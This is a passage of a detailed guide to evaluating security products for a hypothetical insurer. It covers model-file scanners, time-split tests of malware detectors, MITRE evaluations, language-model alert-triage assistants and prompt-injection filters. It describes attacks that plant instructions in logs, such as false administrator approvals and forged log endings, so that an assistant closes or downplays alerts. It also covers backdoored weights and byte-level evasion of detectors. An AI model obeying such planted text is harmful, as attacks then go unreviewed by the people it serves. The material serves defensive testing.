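| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) | 94% |
| ModelTracer | Trial load | 40 (48%) | 0 | 100% |
| Weights-only unpickler | Fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (38%) | 62% |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each model type | 0 | 51 (20%) | 80% |

ModelTracer missed many malicious samples because it looked for only four kinds of system request and ignored malicious code that read or wrote files. Of the nine samples ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its list, three loaded more code at run time, and one hid code after the point where ModelScan stopped reading.

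Both allowlists detected all 84 malicious models, but the way the sample was collected makes this result less impressive. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, so the sample could not include malware on the site that both projects had missed. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners.

The share of harmless models that load depends heavily on which models a company uses. PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries in the test, but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a popular library for recognising objects in images. An insurer that used YOLOv11 to assess photographs of damage might find PickleBall unusable. The weights-only unpickler rejected 38% of the harmless models in the same test, but under 2% of 3,000 well-liked text-generation models in another study. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle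 models, 15% contained something it would reject.

SafePickle did well on its developers' own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files. On PickleBall's files, the version trained on that collection detected 93% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan detected 97% and wrongly flagged 7%. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for SafePickle on these files and 0.76 for PickleBall, and conclude that SafePickle is better. With the stated numbers of files, however, SafePickle's two rates give an F1 of about 0.59, while PickleBall's rates do give 0.76. Unless the test used a different mix of files, these results don't support the conclusion that SafePickle is better than PickleBall.

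Scoring rules can change the result just as much. Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in PickleBall's collection, while Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6% of them. The results probably differ because Ohayon and colleagues counted any reported issue as a verdict of "malicious". The insurer should decide in advance whether a warning blocks a file.

### Results on new attacks and public hubs

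Denylists perform much worse against new attacks. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested scanners on 85 malicious models from an earlier study and 3,000 created for the new one. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85 known models but none of the 3,000 new ones. Fickling caught all 3,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so its alerts barely distinguished malicious models from harmless ones.

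The new attacks depend on code outside the model file, so the victim has to install an extra package or download an accompanying file. That makes the attacks harder to carry out, though many genuine models come with instructions to do similar things. In one class of attack, the extra package replaces code that an allowlist trusts. The weights-only unpickler caught only 39 of the 1,000 models in that class, because it checks a function's name but not whether its code has changed.

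Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One of them, which would have given an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Among static scanners, ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These percentages are useful for comparing the four static scanners but not for judging ModelShield, because the 41 are only the malicious models it found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

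When roughly one model in 3,500 is malicious, even a scanner with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. ModelTracer flagged none of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall test. Its developers had earlier scanned 12,793 hub models and found 14 malicious ones, and according to Ali and Case, 84% of the models the developers flagged were harmless. If both figures describe the same scan, it produced about 73 false alarms, or 0.6% of the models scanned. At that rate, a test on 252 harmless models could easily produce no false alarms.

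### When "clean" means "not scanned"

A scanner can look accurate if its unfinished scans aren't counted. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 groups. It caught 22 of the malicious groups and didn't finish analysing the other 48. Its detection rate was 100% if unfinished scans are excluded and 31% if they count as misses. Software that treats "no alarm" as "clean" would let all 48 through.

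ModelAudit classified every group and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. Lan and colleagues note that these warnings may still be useful, since the harmless files contained features that could run code. Adding the other two scanners to ModelAudit caught no more malicious groups and removed none of its false alarms. Adding either of the other scanners to ModelScan would have helped, because each caught the 48 malicious groups that ModelScan left unfinished.

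A missing warning on a public hub's page is very weak evidence that a model file is safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that for unsupported formats, one scanner on Hugging Face returned "not a model" while another reported "No issue". Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples of their attacks to four hubs. One of Hugging Face's five scanners flagged two of the three classes of attack, and none flagged the third. OpenCSG's scanner didn't scan the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for model files.

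Researchers have begun to report scanning coverage separately from missed attacks and false alarms. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a pickle scanner, lists all three as measures.

### A test procedure

The insurer should test its scanner with four sets of files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data. It should also record the scanner's version and settings.

The first set, used for the static test, contains known malicious files from published collections. Some should be newer than the scanner's last update, because its developers may have tuned it on the older ones.

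The second set is harmless files with unusual features, such as models from libraries that define their own types of object. Hugging Face's scanner flags one popular model for finding names in English text, though Kellas and colleagues reviewed the model by hand and found it harmless. The insurer should include the kinds of model its engineers use and check that each one still loads and gives the same answers as before.

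The third set contains damaged or nested files. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious models on Hugging Face that abused pickle in a new way. Ohayon and colleagues describe these files as deliberately corrupted to disrupt scanners but still able to run code when loaded. Other attackers put a pickle inside an archive that the loader can open but the scanner can't. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for a related flaw, where two programs interpret the same pickle differently, so a scanner may not detect what the loader will run.

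The fourth set contains files in formats the scanner doesn't support. The only correct result is "unsupported", whatever is in them. Here are invented results for the insurer's scanner.

| Test files | Total | Alarm | Clean | Incomplete or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malicious | 60 | 45 | 3 | 12 |
| Harmless with unusual features | 100 | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Damaged or nested, with malicious code | 20 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
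| Unsupported formats | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The vendor could report that the scanner caught 45 of the 48 known malicious files on which it reached a verdict, or 94%. The insurer should use 45 of 60, or 75%. The eight unsupported files marked "clean" are a worse problem than the three misses in the first row, because the scanner approved files it couldn't read.

The insurer also has to test the software that acts on the scanner's result. Testers should stop one scan halfway, make another exceed the time limit, and submit a file that is too large for the scanner. If any of these files reaches the engineers, the system fails open. The software should release a file automatically only after a completed scan with a "clean" result. If the scan is incomplete, the file should go to a second scanner or a person.

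### Packages and add-ons

An attack can depend on an extra package, so the insurer must check everything it installs to run the model. Scanners for such add-ons also disagree widely. *After the Party* (2026) examined a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw agents. Three scanners each produced a result for at least 97% of the listings. All three covered 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on whether to flag 23,702 of them.

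Most flags meant only "suspicious". A scanner based on a language model gave 22,862 such labels and labelled only one listing malicious. It performed best on a separately checked set of listings, but found only about 61% of those that deserved a flag. The insurer should apply the same four tests to its package scanner and install only specific versions it has already checked, so that a later release can't be installed unnoticed.

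### Red-teaming toolkits

Once the model is loaded, red-teaming tools can test how it behaves before the insurer puts it into use. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes a free bundle of 14 such tools, including Garak, PyRIT and Fickling, that engineers can install together.

Kaplan and colleagues match six of the bundle's capabilities to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and to a framework from their employer, Databricks. For example, they match testing for jailbreaks and direct prompt injection to three ATLAS techniques, and scanning for malicious pickles to two others. They call the result "comprehensive coverage" of areas such as prompt injection and data leakage. But the six capabilities match only nine distinct techniques, and ATLAS had at least 66 at the time. Under the grades used earlier for coverage claims, this matching counts as documentation rather than a test result.

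A buyer can use the mapping to see which kinds of attack the tools can try, but not how often they would find an existing weakness. A tool with 500 probes for prompt injection might send 500 versions of one attack and miss a different one that works. The insurer could measure a detection rate by building a copy of its assistant with 20 known weaknesses and counting how many the toolkit finds. If the toolkit found 12, the rate would be 60% for those kinds of weakness.

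These tools are even less likely to find a backdoor, because its trigger could be any phrase and a fixed list of probes probably won't include it.

### The insurer's downloaded model

In an invented example, the insurer's download contains weights in safetensors, a pickle file of training settings, a Python script and a list of packages. The scanner reports the weights as clean, raises an alarm on the pickle file and returns "unsupported" for the script. A summary page that showed only the result for the weights would hide the unresolved alarm and the unchecked script.

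The insurer doesn't need the training settings to run the model, so it deletes the pickle file without investigating the alarm. It replaces the script with the standard version of the same architecture from a library it already trusts. It checks the packages, then loads the model on an isolated machine and watches for unexpected files or network connections. Finally, it records a cryptographic hash of each approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can confirm that its server is running what it tested.

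After that, a clean result justifies loading those exact files with those versions of the software. The publisher's next release needs a new scan. A clean result doesn't justify giving the model more access to customer records, because the weights could still contain a backdoor. The rule limiting whom the assistant may email therefore has to stay. It would block an email to a stranger whether the instruction came from a document or from something the model learned in training.

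## Testing products that use machine learning to detect attacks

Even if its model files are clean, the insurer still has to protect its laptops, where staff open attachments from the same strangers who write to the claims assistant. The malware detector on those laptops has to recognise programs that didn't exist when its vendor trained it, so a fair test has to use programs that are newer than its training data.

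To build such a detector, a vendor collects files, labels each one malicious or harmless, and converts it into features, which are measurable properties such as the functions a program calls. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. The finished detector, like many prompt filters, gives each new file a score and compares it with a threshold. Intrusion detectors work similarly on network traffic, although some learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it.

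The usual test holds back a random part of the sample collection and measures how well the detector labels it. But malware comes in families of near-copies, and a random split puts members of each family in both the training and test sets. The detector may train on a family's December version and then get credit for recognising the November one. On a real laptop, it would have to detect new families without having trained on any of their members.

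### What random splits hide

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known research classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It first split the apps into training and test sets at random, then trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The scores are F1, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms.

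| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Split by date, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Split by date, 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows no decline, although it covers the same dates as the second. It includes so few harmless apps that few false alarms are possible, and a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95. The 10% malware share is the realistic one, since estimates of malware's share of Android apps ranged from 6% to about 19%. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

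Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. Every training file must be older than every test file. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old files from new ones. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

Files from different sources can mislead a classifier in the same way as files from different years. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and the malware detector DREBIN caught 96% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 85%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five features most influential in labelling apps harmless. Accuracy, the share of all apps labelled correctly, fell only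 from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who looked at accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Arp and colleagues also retested Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet of network traffic. On a recording of an infection by the Mirai malware, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets caught 99.6%. They argue that the attack in the recording was too conspicuous to show whether Kitsune's complexity was worth having. They don't recommend counting packets as a defence.

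Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten machine-learning pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. At least 90% of the papers used data that was unrepresentative to some degree, and 73% trained on information that a real detector wouldn't have had. The papers weren't a random sample, but the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

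Uncertain labels affect even the careful tests. Pendlebury and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus products. They called an app harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and they excluded the apps in between, which make up about 13% of the source collection. Arp and colleagues, who include Pendlebury and two of his co-authors, later warned against removing uncertain files from a test set. A detector in use has to judge those files too, so even the lower scores in the table may be too high. VirusTotal's verdicts also take about a year to settle, so the labels in a test on last month's malware may still change.

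### Testing month by month

A time-ordered test trains the detector on files up to a certain date, scores it separately on each later month and plots the scores. To compare detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues reduce the plot to one number, the area under time:

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*(*k*) is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a third classifier that used deep learning. DREBIN was better than the third classifier for the first few months, but the AUT doesn't show this. A detector whose monthly F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.70 and then 0.62 has an AUT of 0.785, the same as one that scores 0.785 every month.

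Retraining slows the decline, at a price. These are the costs and results for DREBIN over the two test years.

| Strategy | Apps for experts to label | Apps set aside undecided | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Set aside low-confidence apps | 0 | 10,283 | 0.72 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 5% each month | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 |
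| Label everything each month | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 |

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling everything takes about 900 working days, while labelling 1% takes about nine and achieves more than half of the improvement. Setting apps aside saves work only if nobody has to inspect them later, which would take about 129 days. Setting aside 3,595 apps also didn't help MaMaDroid, whose AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

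Recent studies treat the decline as established and mostly try to make updates use fewer resources or to time them better. An extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. *DRMD* (2025) keeps the three rules and trains one system to classify files, choose which ones need expert labels and set others aside. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes MADAR, which retrains on a mix of typical and unusual older samples to use fewer resources.

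Splitting files into training and test sets by date also requires correct dates. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the date a piece of malware was created is generally unknown. Testers can use the recorded compilation date, which the malware's author can falsify, or the date when a scanning service first received the file, which may be much later. *Trouble With Time* (2026) examines both kinds of date in EMBER2024, a malware dataset used in current research. An old file with a recent date may end up in the test set as "new" malware after the detector has trained on related files.

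The insurer shouldn't expect its own detector's score to fall by a third, as DREBIN's did. DREBIN and MaMaDroid were research classifiers for Android that the testers did not update for two years, whereas vendors update commercial products often. Pendlebury and colleagues also say that Windows malware needs separate experiments.

The insurer can't retrain its vendor's model, but it can test versions of the product on malware that appeared after their release. It asks the vendor for the version from a year ago and each monthly update since. It then tests the old version on malware from every later month, and each update on malware from the month after its release. The testers turn off online lookups because the vendor's servers may already have records of the files. This removes part of the product's protection, so the results may understate how well it works on a connected laptop. The results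 below are invented and use 500 malicious files for each month.

| Month | Year-old version: blocked | Current update: blocked | Current update: held for review | Current update: let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 485 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 410 | 460 | 30 | 10 |
| 12 | 350 | 415 | 75 | 10 |

The vendor could truthfully say its updated product let through only 2% of malware all year. But the share it blocked by itself fell from 97% to 83%, and the insurer's staff had to handle the difference. They would also have to review any harmless files the detector held, so the testers should run new harmless programs from the same months and record those results too.

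### Evasion with files that still run

Some of the change in malware is deliberate evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functions, disguised code and adaptation to new environments among the main sources of change. According to *Trident* (2026), earlier research found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and rework them until no scanner detects them. A time-ordered test therefore includes some evasion, but only against the products those developers targeted.

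To test whether malware can evade a product, testers have to alter the malware specifically to evade that product. An easy mistake is to alter the list of features instead of the file. A researcher can change the number of imported functions in the list from 40 to zero, but if the program needs those functions to encrypt the victim's files, removing them from the file would produce ransomware that doesn't work. Changing one part of a file also tends to alter several features at once, so the edited list may not correspond to any program that could exist.

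A tester should alter the malicious file itself, run it on an isolated machine and check that it still does its damage. A missed detection counts as a success for the attacker only if the altered file passes this check. Experiments that alter only the features extracted from a file can make a detector look weaker than it is, because they include attacks that no working file could carry out. They can also lead a vendor to strengthen the product against those attacks and neglect feasible ones.

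Attacks that modify working files have succeeded against real products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the 2025 study with the random-search attacker, examined how Gmail checks attachments. One model identifies each file's type and sends the file to a suitable malware detector. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled that model in 90% of cases. After the researchers added a defence, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. Testing only the malware detectors would have missed this weakness, because the attack worked by getting files sent to the wrong detector.

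In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a single alteration that got most of the malware they tried past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus, a product much like the insurer's. Cylance then issued a fix. The result is no guide to the current product, but it shows why testers should try one quick change on many files before they spend days on a single file.

How well a security product blocks an attack tool can depend on which method the tool uses. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) describes simulations that Picus Labs ran in companies' live networks. Security products blocked a well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when the tool used its most familiar method, but 17% and 3% of the time when it used two others. Picus attributes the difference to signatures that match the famous version of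 the attack. The figures cover whole sets of defences, not just machine-learning products, and Picus sells this kind of testing. Even so, a vendor who says its product "stops" a named tool should say which of the tool's methods it tested.

### What MITRE's evaluations record

MITRE runs a prominent public evaluation of endpoint products, which detect and block attacks on laptops and servers. Its testers re-enact the documented methods of a real group of attackers step by step. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German guide to reading the results, explains that MITRE records whether a product reported each step and how informative the report was. The lowest grade, "None", means the step succeeded without an alert. Sophos lists three higher grades that count as detections: "General", "Tactic" and "Technique". "Tactic" means the report identified what the attacker was trying to do, and "Technique"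 means it identified how.

MITRE also tests whether products block attacks and whether they raise alarms about normal activity. After the 2024 round, the evaluations' general manager told CyberScoop (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*) that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. If the false-positive rate is the share of normal activity flagged and the detection rate is the share of malicious activity flagged, those products did worse than random alarms.

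MITRE publishes the counts without scores or rankings, and says each organisation should use them to decide which product fits its needs. Vendors then calculate their own percentages. Suppose a product gets "Technique" for 60 of 90 steps, "Tactic" for 10, "General" for 12 and "None" for 8. Its vendor could report 67%, 78% or 91%, depending on which grades it counts. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%.

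A perfect result also has limits. IT-Administrator calls the evaluation an open-book test, because MITRE names the attackers months ahead and vendors can prepare their products. Vendors may also change settings during the test, and MITRE marks any detection that depended on a change. Palo Alto Networks advertises "100% technique-level detections" without such changes in two rounds, which is a stronger claim than 100% alone. Field Effect (2026) advertises detections across 100% of attack steps in 2024, but it isn't on MITRE's list of participants in that year's Enterprise round. Its figure presumably comes from a different MITRE evaluation, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor means.

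The latest published Enterprise results date from December 2025. MITRE (2025) based one scenario on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff and exploits cloud services, and the other on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE included attacks on cloud systems for the first time and gave more weight to blocking attacks and producing useful alerts. Because MITRE has changed its measures several times, a vendor's results from different rounds aren't comparable.

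Eleven vendors took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. MITRE listed 19 vendors for 2024, and only eight of them returned. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that did not. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggests that some vendors preferred to spend their effort on their own products, probably because of other investments and market conditions. Given its record, Palo Alto Networks is unlikely to have stayed out because of bad results. The insurer shouldn't treat a vendor's absence as evidence for or against its product.

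MITRE is preparing a 2026 round, but vendors can also have their products tested elsewhere. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) gives results for 14 products tested against 50 multi-stage attacks. Eleven reached the 92% needed for certification. The laboratory doesn't name the other three, so a product missing from the certified list may have failed or never entered.

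### Assistants that triage alerts

Detectors produce more alerts than most security teams can investigate. Vendors now sell language-model assistants that close some alerts and pass others to a person. A wrongly closed alert may get no further review, so the share of real attacks that an assistant dismisses matters more than its overall accuracy.

Published results vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised every real attack and 46 of 50 false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common assistant designs on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%.

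The first test supplied a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, while Tsegai and colleagues made the assistants search the logs for evidence themselves. Tsegai and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4.1, so the gap in results can't be attributed to searching alone. But their records show that searching was a problem. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The assistants treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, when they may have searched for the wrong thing. Asking them to check their own work made the results worse, with one design correcting 16 wrong decisions on review but reversing 79 right ones.

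Tsegai and colleagues then built an assistant called AIDA, in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the result. AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and had an F1 of 0.958. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

This result has the same weakness as the test of Kitsune. Two types of alert about failed web requests accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated those two types and dismissed everything else would have missed only five attacks, with no false alarms and an F1 of 0.989. The rule beats AIDA on this data, but it would be useless on a network where ordinary visitors cause the same errors. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. Their evidence that common designs miss attacks is stronger than their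 evidence that AIDA would catch them elsewhere.

Assistants may also leave many false alarms for people to handle. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an assistant caught 97.1% of real attacks but passed 85 of 319 false alarms on to people. *CORTEX* (2025) used several cooperating agents to cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the median time per alert rose from about 45 seconds to 152. That is still fast for an investigation, but it could matter when many alerts arrive at once.

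Randomised trials give the best evidence on time saved. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft assistant on 167 analysts who sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Bono calculates that analysts with the assistant found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that the assistant makes no mistakes. At an accuracy closer to Microsoft's large-scale measurements, the ratio is about five, or about three if malicious emails are more common.

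Most of the gain comes from not showing analysts the emails that the assistant considers harmless. When analysts did see them, the assistant's verdict influenced them heavily. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had labelled harmless, while analysts without the assistant missed 17% of the same emails. Bono concludes that having people check those verdicts has little benefit. But if nobody checks them, every attack the assistant misses stays missed, so a buyer who accepts his conclusion needs to know the miss rate precisely.

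A second trial, by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and the vendor Dropzone AI, had 148 participants and two scenarios. Those who used Dropzone's product finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. An earlier Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), linked adoption of Microsoft's assistant with a 30% shorter time to resolve incidents, but other differences between the companies that adopted it and those that didn't might explain the result.

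These time savings don't account for attackers who plant instructions to the assistant in the logs it reads. They can do this because logs record text that the attacker chooses, such as web addresses and attempted usernames. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o mini with artificial logs, using 120 malicious entries in each test. Directly telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. Falsely claiming that a security administrator had approved the entry worked 68% of the time, but this fell to 15% when the prompt marked log text as untrusted.

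Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. With no defence, forged formatting that imitated the end of the log led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. Limiting the model to fixed output formats reduced this to 38%. Across all tasks and attacks, that defence reduced the average success rate to 11.8%, but this average includes two kinds of attack that hardly ever worked. The other two kinds still succeeded almost a quarter of the time.

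These rates apply to one small, old model, and newer ones may resist the same text better. On the other hand, this was only a static test.

### What to ask about the laptop detector

Before renewing the licence, the insurer should request the evidence below and decide in advance which results would rule out the detector. The thresholds are invented, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

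| Evidence to request | Disqualifying result |
|---|---|
| Monthly counts on malware newer than the version tested | The current update lets through more than 5% in two successive months |
| Number of files held for review, by month | More than 50 in a month, the most that staff can inspect |
| False alarms on the insurer's own software | It blocks the claims software, or more than one in 1,000 other harmless programs |
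| An evasion test on altered files that still run | One cheap change gets more than 10% of known malware past it |
| MITRE's original counts for the product, with setting changes marked | The advertised detections need settings that the insurer wouldn't use |
| Tests of any triage assistant with instructions planted in file names and logs | The planted text gets a real alert closed without human review |

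The evasion threshold is deliberately lenient because the insurer might find no product to buy if it rejected every one that failed once in 1,000 tries. But in the insurer's threat model, the malware author can try 1,000 files on his own copy of the detector and needs only one that works. The insurer should therefore still run the longer search, record how many tries it took before a file first evaded the detector, and check whether anything else on the laptop stopped that file once it ran.

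The detector in the hypothetical monthly test fails by these standards. It never let through more than 2% of the malware, but it held 75 malicious files in the last month, and staff can inspect only 50. The insurer could ask the vendor to block held files automatically and then repeat the test on harmless software. If automatic blocking stops the claims software from running, the insurer needs either more reviewers or a different detector.

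## Judging which deployments a product suits

If a company has more reviewers than the insurer, it could reasonably renew its licence for the same laptop detector. The suitability of a prompt filter depends even more on the deployment, which determines what text the filter can read, what it can stop and how much harm a missed attack does.

### One filter in four deployments

Suppose four companies install the same prompt filter.

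| Deployment | What the filter can read | What it can stop | What a miss may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without private data | Visitors' messages and the chatbot's replies | A message or a reply | An offensive or false answer that a visitor publishes |
| Internal search assistant | Employees' questions, answers and, if connected there, retrieved documents | A document or an answer | A misleading answer, or a confidential file shown to the wrong employee |
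| Agent with tools | Text that the tools return and, if connected there, the agent's calls | A document or a call | An email or payment that nobody can take back |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Any text the company routes through it | Whatever the company lets it stop | Depends on what the model can do |

The last two rows overlap, and the insurer's assistant belongs in both.

The public chatbot is the easiest case. A visitor whose harmless question the filter blocks can usually reword it, so the operator can tolerate some false alarms. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a free safety filter from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. Two other filters rejected only one and three of the prompts, but the paper attributes this partly to more permissive rules. The insurer's own trial showed that it would find a rate similar to Llama Guard's much harder to tolerate.

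For an internal search assistant, the false-alarm rate depends on what the company's documents are about. The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly because technical documents contain text that looks like instructions. If the assistant retrieves five documents per question and the errors are independent, about a quarter of questions will trigger at least one false alarm. An IT department would find this much more annoying than a sales team whose files contain no commands. The filter also has no information about which employees may read a document unless the company connects it to the permissions system.

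Filters raise more false alarms when they protect agents, because much of what agents read is the output of other software. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. One of Protect AI's detectors flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the tool outputs in one benchmark and 67% in the other. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." an injection score of 1.00. Because one false alarm can stop a whole task, Protect AI's detector would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first benchmark and PIGuard 60%. False alarms probably explain much of the drop in agents' performance with these two filters in the earlier test by Nasr and colleagues.

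A good detection rate on one kind of input may not carry over to another either. Detectors were tested on three benchmarks with static attacks, using thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2% of those in the first of two agent benchmarks. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included over 1,000 inputs from the benchmark on which it did well. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style inputs from other sources, did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82% and 100% of the injections.

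A company that hosts its own model can choose from more products, because it can use detectors that read the model's internal state. Liu mentions AlignSentinel, which recognises instructions that don't serve the user's task. It uses the model's attention features, a record of how parts of the text influence one another, which customers of an outside provider usually can't obtain. But a company that hosts its own model has to supply every safeguard itself, because no outside provider screens requests to the model.

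### Why most alerts are false

The insurer receives few attacks, so even a good filter will produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, 20 of the month's 200,000 items are attacks, and a filter better than the one in the earlier trial detects 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items.

True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19

False alerts: 199,980 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000

Share of alerts that are real: 19 / 2,019 ≈ 0.9%

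If false alerts take three minutes each to check, the insurer spends 100 hours a month on them, more than half of a full-time job.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detectors. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

Pr[attack given alert] = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is then 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts are real.

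Catching more attacks would hardly help the insurer, because even if its filter caught all 20, 99% of the alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could raise only 19 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or a hundredth of the rate in the example. The Horizon-Labs detector raised no false alarms in Liu's first agent benchmark, but it flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs in the second. At that rate, the insurer would get about 1,400 false alerts a month.

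Axelsson thought that staff would start to ignore a detector if half of its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this with computer security staff, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The arithmetic depends on the base rate, which the insurer can only guess, but not on Axelsson's judgement. With 200 attacks a month instead of 20, about 9% of alerts would be real, and with 2,000, about half would be.

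Recent tests of detectors often use a far higher proportion of attacks than a company would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, and attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated in *PIDS-Bench* that 89% of one detector's alerts would be real if there were nine harmless items per attack, but only 7% if there were 999, and the insurer has 9,999.

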